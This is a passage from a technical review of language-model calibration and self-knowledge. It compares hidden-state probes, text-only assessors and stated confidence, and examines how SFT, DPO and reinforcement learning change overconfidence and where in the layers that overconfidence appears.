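where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score isn't a probability, so the results concern ranking only. About 160 labelled questions gave robust performance, and 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540.

They compared this probe with the model's stated confidence and with an "assessor", a classifier that sees only the text of the question. A separate OpenAI text encoder converts each question into 3,072 numbers, and the assessor learns from these which questions the target model gets right. They trained both the probe and the assessor only on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

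| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Assessor (text only) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, so an AUROC of 0.78 there is not evidence of a signal beyond the wording of the question. On the other datasets, excluding GSM8K, where no method worked, the probe beat the assessor in 23 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that the question text does not.

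That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The assessor uses logistic regression, which fits the training questions more closely than a difference of averages does and so may transfer worse. It also uses a text encoder, which serves a different purpose from a language model that answers questions and may represent facts less usefully. Another language model's hidden states would be a harder baseline to beat.

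### Confidence before and after solving

Estimating confidence before the answer takes little compute, while an estimate made afterwards can use whatever the model worked out while answering. Kale prompted for confidence both before and after the answer on three types of question, so the two can be compared directly. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem. The table gives average AUROC for stated confidence and for probes in five post-trained open models.

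| Questions | Stated, before | Stated, after | Probe, before | Distilled probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Solving the problem improved both stated confidence and the probes. In all three domains, though, a probe run before the model solved the problem ranked the answers at least as well as the confidence the model stated afterwards. The gap is 0.04 for factual questions and negligible for mathematics. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same domain, while the stated confidence came directly from the model.

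Results were more mixed for two commercial models, which were evaluated only on stated confidence. For GPT-5.4, AUROC rose slightly after solving in every domain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic.

Kale's distilled probe is meant to approximate the post-answer estimate before the model answers. First, a probe on the hidden states after the answer assigns each training question a probability $t_i$. A second probe then learns to predict $t_i$ from the hidden states before the answer, by minimizing $\sum_i(\hat c_i-t_i)^2$. Only the second probe is needed at run time, which avoids the 2.2 to 2.5 times higher compute use of answering first.

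The distilled probe has a higher AUROC than the ordinary probe that runs before the answer, even though both use the same hidden states. It learns from a graded target instead of a yes-or-no label, which makes better use of a small training set. Kale's training sets had at most about 1,000 questions, so the advantage might shrink with more labels. Kale also reports that distillation beats ordinary training with as few as 25 examples. That comparison favours distillation, because the probe that supplied the 25 targets had learned from the full labelled training set.

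Distilled probes transferred to other datasets of the same type, but between domains, say from factual recall to mathematics, they gave no consistent improvement.

### The model's own ability, or a hard question

A head that predicts from the question whether a model will answer correctly could be learning what that particular model knows, or only which questions are generally hard, such as those about obscure people. To tell these apart, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Most questions were easy or hard for both models, so the researchers looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

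Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each head's average was about 0.06 higher on the questions only its own model got right, which is a small but real sign of model-specific information.

They also trained each model to predict the other's success. When predicting B's success, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 when starting from A. When predicting A's success, the AUROC was 0.863 with either starting model.

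Later work was less encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct, and that classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings did about as well as those trained on frozen hidden states. They also replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original correctness labels, so the classifier could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. This classifier still matched the one trained on frozen hidden states, though it did much worse than the LoRA version trained on the real answers.

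Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned models to predict success from the question alone, as P(IK) does. Llama3-70B predicted its own success on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate, and the similar scores are weak evidence for or against privileged information. Their other experiments, with and without fine-tuning, also support their conclusion.

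A researcher can separate the two explanations by training two heads on the same labels, which record whether the target model gets each question right. One head uses the target model's hidden states. The other uses a different model's hidden states, or a text encoder's representation of the question. If the first head relies only on the question's general difficulty, the second should do just as well.

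Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a tie on the full test set could hide real self-knowledge. Suppose the target model and another model are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A head that perfectly predicted the other model's results, using no information about the target, would also predict the target's results correctly on those 80 questions, but it would be wrong on the 20 where the models differ.

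In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on post-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with a text encoder as a further baseline. They probed the hidden state at the last token of the question. On full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the target's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

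They then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, the target's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which would fit the model retrieving a fact from memory, or failing to.

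The 5% gain shows that the hidden states contain some model-specific information about factual recall, but it probably overstates how useful that information is. On the disputed questions, any sign in the outside model's hidden states that it will answer correctly misleads the outside probe. On an ordinary mix of questions, the gain was close to zero for most models. AUROC was also much lower on the disputed questions than on the full sets.

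Comparing a probe with human judgement is a weaker test. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes on mathematics and coding questions capture a notion of difficulty that differs systematically from human ratings and changes with how the model samples its answers. This is compatible with the null result of Ashuach and colleagues on mathematics, because another language model may do poorly on the same problems for the same reasons.

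Comparing several answers to one question also holds difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. It measures hidden states early in the reasoning, before the model has committed to an answer. Once the baseline includes question difficulty, these states add little to predictions across different questions, but they still help to tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same question. P(IK) can't make that distinction, since it gives every attempt at a question the same score.

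## The same measurements before and after post-training

Most of the studies so far examined one version of a model at a time. To find out how post-training affects a model's information about its own errors, researchers have to make the same measurement on a base model and on the post-trained model built from it.

### Repairing calibration with one temperature

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment of this kind on an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the study's base models. The assistant's calibration curves were far from the diagonal on three evaluations. Dividing all of its logits by a temperature of $T = 2.5$, the same value for every evaluation, largely corrected the curves.

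If $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$, the rescaled probability is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, which lowers high confidences. In the example with a hundred questions, Model B was overconfident but ranked the questions well. If we treat its scores as yes-or-no probabilities, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.85 into 0.67. ECE falls from 0.27 to 0.15, and AUROC stays at 0.77. Model C gave every answer a confidence of 0.99. A temperature can lower that score but can't separate the answers, because equal scores stay equal at any temperature.

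With more than two options, a temperature can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the model splits its probability 0.60 to 0.40 between two options on one question, and on another gives one option 0.65 and divides the rest evenly among three others. The second question has the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 2.5 the confidences become 0.54 and 0.40, and the order reverses. The rescaling uses only differences that were already in the logits.

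So the 2022 result suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened this model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues expected this, since reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviours that earn the most reward. They note that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But their calibration curves include the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. It is easier for a model to give an implausible option a low probability than to recognise that its own answer may be wrong, so good curves are weaker evidence of the second ability. Kadavath and colleagues give no AUROC for the assistant, and they warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

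### Scoring the answers with the base model

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, made a more detailed comparison with newer models. They used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on four short-answer question sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD) and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They started with the average probability that each post-trained model gives to the tokens of its own answer.

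They tried two replacements for it. The simpler one feeds the question and the post-trained model's answer into the base model, and averages the probabilities the base model gives to the same tokens. This takes a second pass through a full-sized network. The cheaper one runs only the post-trained model. It takes the final-layer hidden state $h^p$ at each token and maps it to an estimate of the base model's hidden state $h^b$ at the same point in the same text:

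$$\phi(h^p)=W h^p+b$$

The researchers choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to minimize the average of $\lVert\phi(h^p)-h^b\rVert^2$. They then pass $\phi(h^p)$ through the base model's output layer to get probabilities. Neither method uses correctness labels. For comparison, they fit an ordinary temperature to the post-trained model's confidence using labelled answers. The table gives ECE averaged over the three models.

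| Questions | Post-trained model's own probabilities | Temperature fitted on labels | Projection to base hidden states | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.264 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.078 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.082 | 0.320 | 0.277 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
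| Average | 0.370 | 0.087 | 0.186 | 0.164 |

Scoring with the base model cuts average ECE by more than half, and the projection does almost as well. But the base model's scores are well calibrated only on TriviaQA and MMLU. On the other three sets, their ECE is still 0.18 to 0.28. One likely reason is that the scores are averaged over tokens. Once an answer has begun with "George", the token "Washington" is nearly certain whether or not Washington is right, and such tokens raise the average in any model.

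Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely remove the information needed for calibration, because a linear projection of the hidden states recovers it. The evidence supports this, but the projection may not need to do more than temperature scaling. If the two models had the same output layer, setting $W$ to the identity matrix divided by $T$, and $b$ to zero, would be exactly temperature scaling. The projection can do far more, since $W$ has about 17 million entries for the Llama model. However, on MMLU the researchers also tested DACA, which learns a single temperature from questions on which the base and post-trained models pick the same option. Its average ECE was 0.058, the same as the projection's.

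The results include ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so how well each method ranks the answers has to be inferred. All the methods score the same answers, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for each. If two methods also have low ECE, any large difference between their Brier scores comes mostly from resolution, which depends on how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the average Brier score was 0.183 for the post-trained models with a temperature fitted on labels and 0.182 for the base models. The post-trained models' own probabilities therefore seem to have kept nearly all of the base models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

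On MMLU, by contrast, the fitted temperature and the base model had similar ECEs for Llama 3.1 (0.031 and 0.038) but different Brier scores (0.202 and 0.147). The base model's score separated right from wrong answers considerably better. DACA, which also uses only the post-trained model's outputs, reached a Brier score of 0.180, so part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers fitted or applied the temperature. The projection scored 0.150, which is the paper's best sign that the final hidden states hold ranking information missing from the post-trained model's output.

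Tan and colleagues also show that, at any confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers above the threshold are more accurate with the projection than with the original probabilities. This doesn't show that the projection ranks answers better, because an overconfident score puts more answers above 0.9, including more wrong ones, even if it ranks them well. A comparison of rankings would have to keep the same number of highest-scoring answers under both scores.

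The developers of the Olmo 2 models released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of post-training. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the model's own probabilities was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. With a projection for each checkpoint, ECE was 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031. Each stage made the output more overconfident, but the later stages did not make the base model's scores harder to recover. The calibration of verbalized confidence improved over the same stages, with ECE falling from 0.300 to 0.205.

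Calibration improved with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.341 to 0.209 for the model's own probabilities and from 0.139 to 0.050 for the projection. Tan and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

Their results also limit how far the 2022 finding generalizes. When they fitted a temperature on one set of short-answer questions and applied it to another, ECE was 0.089 higher on average than when they fitted it on the same set. Accuracy differs a lot between these sets, and a temperature fitted on labels corrects for how inflated the scores are at one level of accuracy. The projection did no worse on average when they moved it between sets.

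### Other measures and other checkpoints

The comparison may depend on which output score the researcher chooses. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, computed many scores for 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The scores, which all come from a single run of the model, include the probability of the top token, the entropy over the whole vocabulary or over the top few tokens, and the number of tokens needed to reach a given share of the probability.

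On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, instruction tuning made calibration significantly worse for many of these scores. The probability of the chosen option was the least consistent score, well calibrated for most models but misleading for the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models. When the same questions had no answer options, some scores were better calibrated after tuning, although the tuned models got fewer of these questions right. Two people graded those answers by hand, so automatic grading is not the cause.

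ECE is an awkward measure for entropies, however. Moore and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary splits its probability evenly between two answers, its normalized entropy is $\ln 2/\ln 32{,}000\approx0.07$, and the implied confidence is 0.93, although its chance of being right is at most one half. Whether such a score appears calibrated depends on the model's accuracy, and AUROC would have been more informative.

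Moore and colleagues also trained probes, but to predict how uncertain people were about each question. For one version of Gemma 2 9B, either base or post-trained, the probe's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with human uncertainty, compared with 0.32 for the best output score. Moore and colleagues did not test the probes on the models' own errors, though the questions that divide people may well be ones that models get wrong.

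Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, fitted correctness probes to several checkpoints. They were training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to use a search tool, and wanted to know when it could safely rely on memory. Their probe is a small neural network that predicts, from the hidden states of the last four layers, whether the model can answer a search query unaided. They kept the language model frozen while fitting the probe.

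| Checkpoint | Probe ECE | Accuracy on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B as released | 0.052 | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after further SFT | 0.034 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after on-policy distillation | 0.045 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-32B as released | 0.041 | 93.7% |

In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the responses and a larger one supplies the target token probabilities. Neither kind of further training harmed the probe's calibration. But the released Qwen3 models had already been through post-training, the step that matters most here, so the comparison leaves it out. The low ECE also comes partly from the labels used to fit each probe.

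In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues let each model answer from memory the 5% of search queries on which its probe was most confident. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.3, while the small model's fell by 4.8 after SFT and by 9.0 after distillation. A probe can be badly wrong about its most confident cases and still have an ECE of 0.045, because a bin with 5% of the queries can add at most 0.05 to ECE.

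### A probe table that repeats the models' accuracy

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for real loss. It compares reasoning models trained in three ways: SFT on long reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, only the reinforcement learning, and only SFT on traces from a stronger model.

Their output measurements show a modest difference. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. For GLM-Z1-32B, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, ECE fell from 0.146 in the base model to 0.120. For DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, ECE rose by 0.042 to 0.156. For two models with only SFT, it rose by 0.073 and 0.015.

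Yao and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, holding out 20% of the questions for testing. They report that probe accuracy rose for the models with both stages and fell sharply for the others, and conclude that a model trained with only one stage loses uncertainty information from its hidden states. The table lists their probe accuracies beside the models' own reported accuracies on TriviaQA.

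| Model | Training | Probe accuracy, before and after | Model's own accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1%, 70.8% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 61.1%, 65.1% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 54.5%, 34.4% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 53.9%, 15.5% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
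| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | SFT only | 63.2%, 47.2% | 63.2%, 47.2% |

Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies. A probe that answered "correct" for every question would produce this pattern, since it would be right exactly as often as the model. But a trained probe should not do this for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which gets 84.5% of the questions wrong. Always answering "wrong" would give the probe 84.5% accuracy, but its accuracy is 15.5%, far below chance for a question with two possible answers.

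Even a probe that always answered "correct" would be unlikely to match the models' accuracies so exactly. A random fifth of the 17,944 questions in the TriviaQA set is about 3,600 questions. A model's accuracy on a sample of that size would typically differ from its accuracy on the full set by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, but these figures agree to a tenth of a point. The most likely explanation is that the table in the May 2025 paper lists the models' accuracies where the probe results should be. Either way, the table gives no evidence that the hidden states lost information.

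Correct probe accuracies might still have supported the claim, but they would have been hard to interpret. DeepMath-Zero answers 54.5% of the questions correctly before its training and 34.4% after, so a probe that always predicted the more common outcome would be right 54.5% of the time before training and 65.6% after. For Qwen3-32B, "before" means the same model with its reasoning mode switched off, so any difference is not an effect of training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they only analysed released models and did not control the training data or settings.

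Some of the wrong answers also had little to do with missing knowledge. Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong TriviaQA answers, 14.7% came from responses that repeated the same flawed reasoning, and in 4.3% the final answer didn't match the reasoning. A model stuck in a loop can fail on a question whose answer it knows, which weakens a probe that tries to predict success from knowledge. DeepMath-Zero's weights also changed very little from its base model's, moving on average less than a two-hundredth as much as GLM-Z1-32B's. Small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour, but a change this small makes wholesale erasure a less natural explanation for the drop in accuracy.

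### Reinforcement learning that reverses the ranking

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They used SFT on correct solutions written by a stronger model for the first, reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers for the second, and on-policy distillation for the third.

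They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probability is concentrated on its next token, which before any reasoning is the first token of the solution. They then checked how well this score predicted whether the majority answer across many attempts would be right. The table gives the average AUROC over four sets of competition mathematics problems, along with the accuracy of a plain majority vote over the finished attempts and of a vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest average confidence.

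| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After on-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 means that the score tends to give more confidence to the problems the model fails. A score with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Reversing the score would give 0.680, better than the starting model's 0.594. On the largest set, with 500 problems, the reversed score gives 0.745, compared with 0.613 for the starting model. The two AIME competition sets have only 30 problems each, so their AUROCs are noisy. Anyone using the score would need labelled problems to discover that it ranks them in the wrong order.

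Kadavath and colleagues warned about this kind of damage in 2022. Rescaling the score with a temperature would leave it misleading, because a temperature is positive and can't reverse the score's direction. A probe fitted on labels could easily learn the reversal, because its weights can be negative.

Confidence measured after the model has finished reasoning is most useful in the reinforcement learning version. Voting among the most confident attempts raises that version's score by 5.4 points but lowers the SFT and distillation versions' scores by about 5 points each. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, correct and incorrect attempts start with nearly the same confidence and separate once the model has committed to an approach. After distillation, incorrect attempts become more confident than correct ones later in the reasoning. Measuring only at the end of the question,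 as Yao and colleagues did with their probe, could miss a signal that emerges later.

Li and colleagues used token probabilities throughout, so their results concern the output, not the hidden states. Their starting model was also already instruction-tuned. Still, they show that the effect of post-training on ranking depends on the training method and the point in the response, and that ECE alone would not reveal a reversal.

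### A fair before-and-after test

A direct test would fit correctness probes to a base model and to every later checkpoint trained from it. It would use the same questions and grader for each, and report the AUROC of both the probe and the output. But post-training changes which of the model's answers are right, so the probe would be predicting different labels at each checkpoint.

The example of the hundred questions shows how much this can matter. The base model correctly answers 45 of the 50 easy questions and 20 of the 50 hard ones. Suppose post-training teaches it the answers to 15 more hard questions and changes nothing else. Suppose also that, both before and after post-training, the hidden states reveal only whether a question is easy or hard.

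| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65 | 80 |
| Accuracy of a probe that always predicts "right" | 65% | 80% |
| AUROC on all 100 questions | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| AUROC on the 85 questions with the same result at both checkpoints | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing rises by 15 points. AUROC falls by 0.11, although the hidden states contain exactly the same information as before. It falls because the hard group now has more right answers, so the difference between easy and hard questions predicts correctness less well.

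Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each checkpoint fixes the problem with accuracy, because a probe that ignores the hidden states then scores 50% at both. It does not fix AUROC, which would still be about 0.66 for the post-trained model if we drew 20 right and 20 wrong answers at random. Comparing the checkpoints on the 85 questions whose results did not change removes the artificial drop. This leaves out the questions that post-training affected most, so a study should also report the result on the full set.

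Another way to hold the labels fixed is to give both checkpoints the same text. For each question, the researcher writes one right and one wrong answer and records each checkpoint's hidden states as it reads them. *LUMOS* uses such pairs, but where possible it takes the wrong answer from the samples of the model under test, so two checkpoints would see different wrong answers. A fixed list would avoid this. However, the post-trained model may then be judging answers it would never give, and a probe that detects false statements may not detect the model's own mistakes. It makes sense to run both versions, one with shared answers and one with each checkpoint's own answers.

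Post-trained models are tuned to a chat format that base models were not trained on, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format itself raises ECE. One run should therefore use the same plain prompt for both checkpoints, and a second should use each model's normal format.

The researcher should choose the layer and the penalty separately for each checkpoint, by AUROC on validation questions, because post-training may move information from one layer to another. No question should appear in both the training and test data, even with a different answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes out-of-fold scoring, which meets this requirement and still uses every question for testing. The researcher trains several probes, leaving a different share of the questions out of each, and scores every answer with the probe that did not train on its question.

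It also helps to apply the base model's probe to the post-trained model without refitting it. If the old probe fails but a new one fitted on the post-trained hidden states does as well as the old one did on the base model, the information is still there but in a different direction. Comparing the probes with a text-only classifier at each checkpoint would show whether either probe does more than recognize hard questions.

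Finally, the test has to be large enough. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall to 0.75 could easily be chance. Detecting a loss that small would take several thousand questions.

None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions. Tan and colleagues come closest to meeting the shared-answers condition because they scored the same text with the base and post-trained models, but they did not fit a correctness probe. The Olmo 2 releases include the base model and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so the models needed for a full test are already public.

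## Where in the network overconfidence appears

The comparisons so far measured confidence at the output or with a probe on the hidden states. Researchers can also follow an answer through the layers to find where the model becomes confident in it. If post-training inflates confidence only in the last few layers, the earlier hidden states may still contain the same information about the model's errors as the base model's hidden states did.

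### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its output layer once, to the final hidden state. The logit lens applies the same output layer to an earlier one. If $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, the lens gives

$$p^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h^{(l)})\bigr)$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. RMSNorm rescales the vector, as the model does before its own output layer, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped after layer $l$. This works because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Unlike a probe, the lens isn't fitted to labelled answers, so it can't pick up a pattern from them.

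Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, applied the lens to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer base model, with prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The country's name became visible at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. One component of layer 10 causes this switch, but the lens missed its role. When the researchers applied the lens to that component's output alone, both the country and the capital had a probability of zero. The component works by turning the hidden state away from the country and toward the capital. More generally, the lens shows which token a layer favours, so it misses information that doesn't favour any token.

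### More confident answers, and more of them wrong

Huang and colleagues used the lens to look for the source of the near-certain errors described earlier. Their main comparison uses questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or above. Two annotators reviewed 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as real factual mistakes.

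| Model | Errors at 0.95 or above, base and post-trained | Share of answers at 0.95 or above that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 and 1,366 | 3.9% and 24.8% | 0.097 and 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 and 1,768 | 2.6% and 25.6% | 0.042 and 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 and 596 | 2.6% and 10.7% | 0.018 and 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 and 560 | 3.2% and 10.5% | 0.017 and 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 and 2,061 | 3.7% and 23.5% | 0.066 and 0.371 |

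When a base model is at least 95% confident, it is right 96% or 97% of the time, as a calibrated model should be. The post-trained versions are right only 74% to 90% of the time at that confidence. Post-training increased LLaMA-3.1-8B's confident errors about sixteenfold, because the model gives four times as many near-certain answers and those answers are four times as likely to be wrong.

The same counts show that the output confidence still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. The post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B gives a confidence of 0.95 or above to 49% of its right answers but only 5% of its wrong ones. A score that recorded only whether confidence reached 0.95 would have an AUROC of 0.72. The base model gives few answers confidence that high and does most of its ranking at lower values, so these counts don't show whether post-training made the ranking better or worse.

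The error counts differ between the paper's main comparison and its breakdown by dataset. For Mistral-7B, near-certain errors rise after post-training from 97 to 1,366 in the main comparison and from 63 to 1,630 in the breakdown. For Qwen3-8B, they increase 35-fold in the main comparison and tenfold in the breakdown. Accuracy falls after post-training for every model in the main comparison but rises for every model in the breakdown. Near-certain errors increase sharply in both, so the direction of that finding is more reliable than its size.

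The weights are only part of the cause of overconfidence. In a separate test of prompt formats, Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models a plain "Q:" and "A:" prompt instead of the chat format. The counts in this test match the breakdown by dataset.

| Model | Base, with worked examples | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
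| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase, but the plain prompt keeps only 51% of it for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The weights matter for all three models, since the plain-prompt counts are still 4 to 14 times the base counts, but the chat format accounts for more of the increase in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. The formats still differ, because the base models also saw an instruction and two worked examples that the plain prompt leaves out.

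Near-certain errors increased at every stage of post-training in the Tülu 3 models, a public series built from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues counted 63 such errors for the base model in this test, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The average entropy of the first answer token also fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9. Preference tuning is therefore one of several contributors.

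### The late surge

Huang and colleagues traced near-certain answers through the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, measuring the logit margin between the two highest-scoring tokens at each layer. The margin stayed at 0.3 or below until about 85% of the way through the network, so the top token was at most 1.35 times as probable as the runner-up. Within three more layers the margin passed 4, making the top token about 55 times as probable. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers.

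Huang and colleagues selected near-certain answers, which weakens this conclusion. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the runner-up has at most 0.05, so the final margin is at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$. Any sample of near-certain answers will therefore have a large final margin, whether the answers are right or wrong and whichever model gave them. (The paper measures confidence as an average over tokens, so the first token's probability can be slightly below 0.95.) The base model's near-certain answers show the same late surge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that post-training causes many more wrong answers to show it.

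Post-training also has little effect on the layer at which Mistral-7B settles on its final token. When the model gets a question wrong, its eventual answer becomes the top token, and stays there, at layer 28.4 on average after post-training and 27.9 before. When it gets a question right, the averages are 27.3 after and 27.2 before. Qwen3-8B settles later after post-training, at layer 35.3 of 36 instead of 32.1, but the delay is the same for right and wrong answers.

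The largest reported difference between base and post-trained models is in the middle layers. At layer 16, the entropy of the lens's predictions was 2.72 standard deviations lower in the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training had narrowed the predictions well before the final layers. Both kinds of model turn a weak preference into a firm answer in the late layers, but the evidence doesn't show that post-training acts mainly there.

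Late layers sometimes lower confidence. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, Lv and colleagues found that the final layer lowers the probability of the right answer. Some of its components mix in frequent tokens such as "and" and "a", and another pushes the hidden state toward an average over the whole vocabulary. Switching off both effects in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%. Lv and colleagues think the damping helps the model avoid the large training loss from confident mistakes. Post-training might weaken this damping, which would be a real late-layer cause of overconfidence, but neither paper tests this.

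A stronger test of the localization claim would compare base and post-trained models on the same questions without selecting answers by confidence. Researchers could also replace the base model's last few layers with the post-trained ones and measure how much of the overconfidence appears in the resulting model.

### Why preference tuning can keep widening the margin

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the growing margins. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Define

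$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is how much further the model favours the preferred response than the reference does. For one pair, the loss and its derivative are

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so training can always lower the loss by increasing $\Delta$ further. If the model doesn't know the fact in question, Huang and colleagues argue, it can do this only by enlarging its final logits, and its first-token margin grows without limit.

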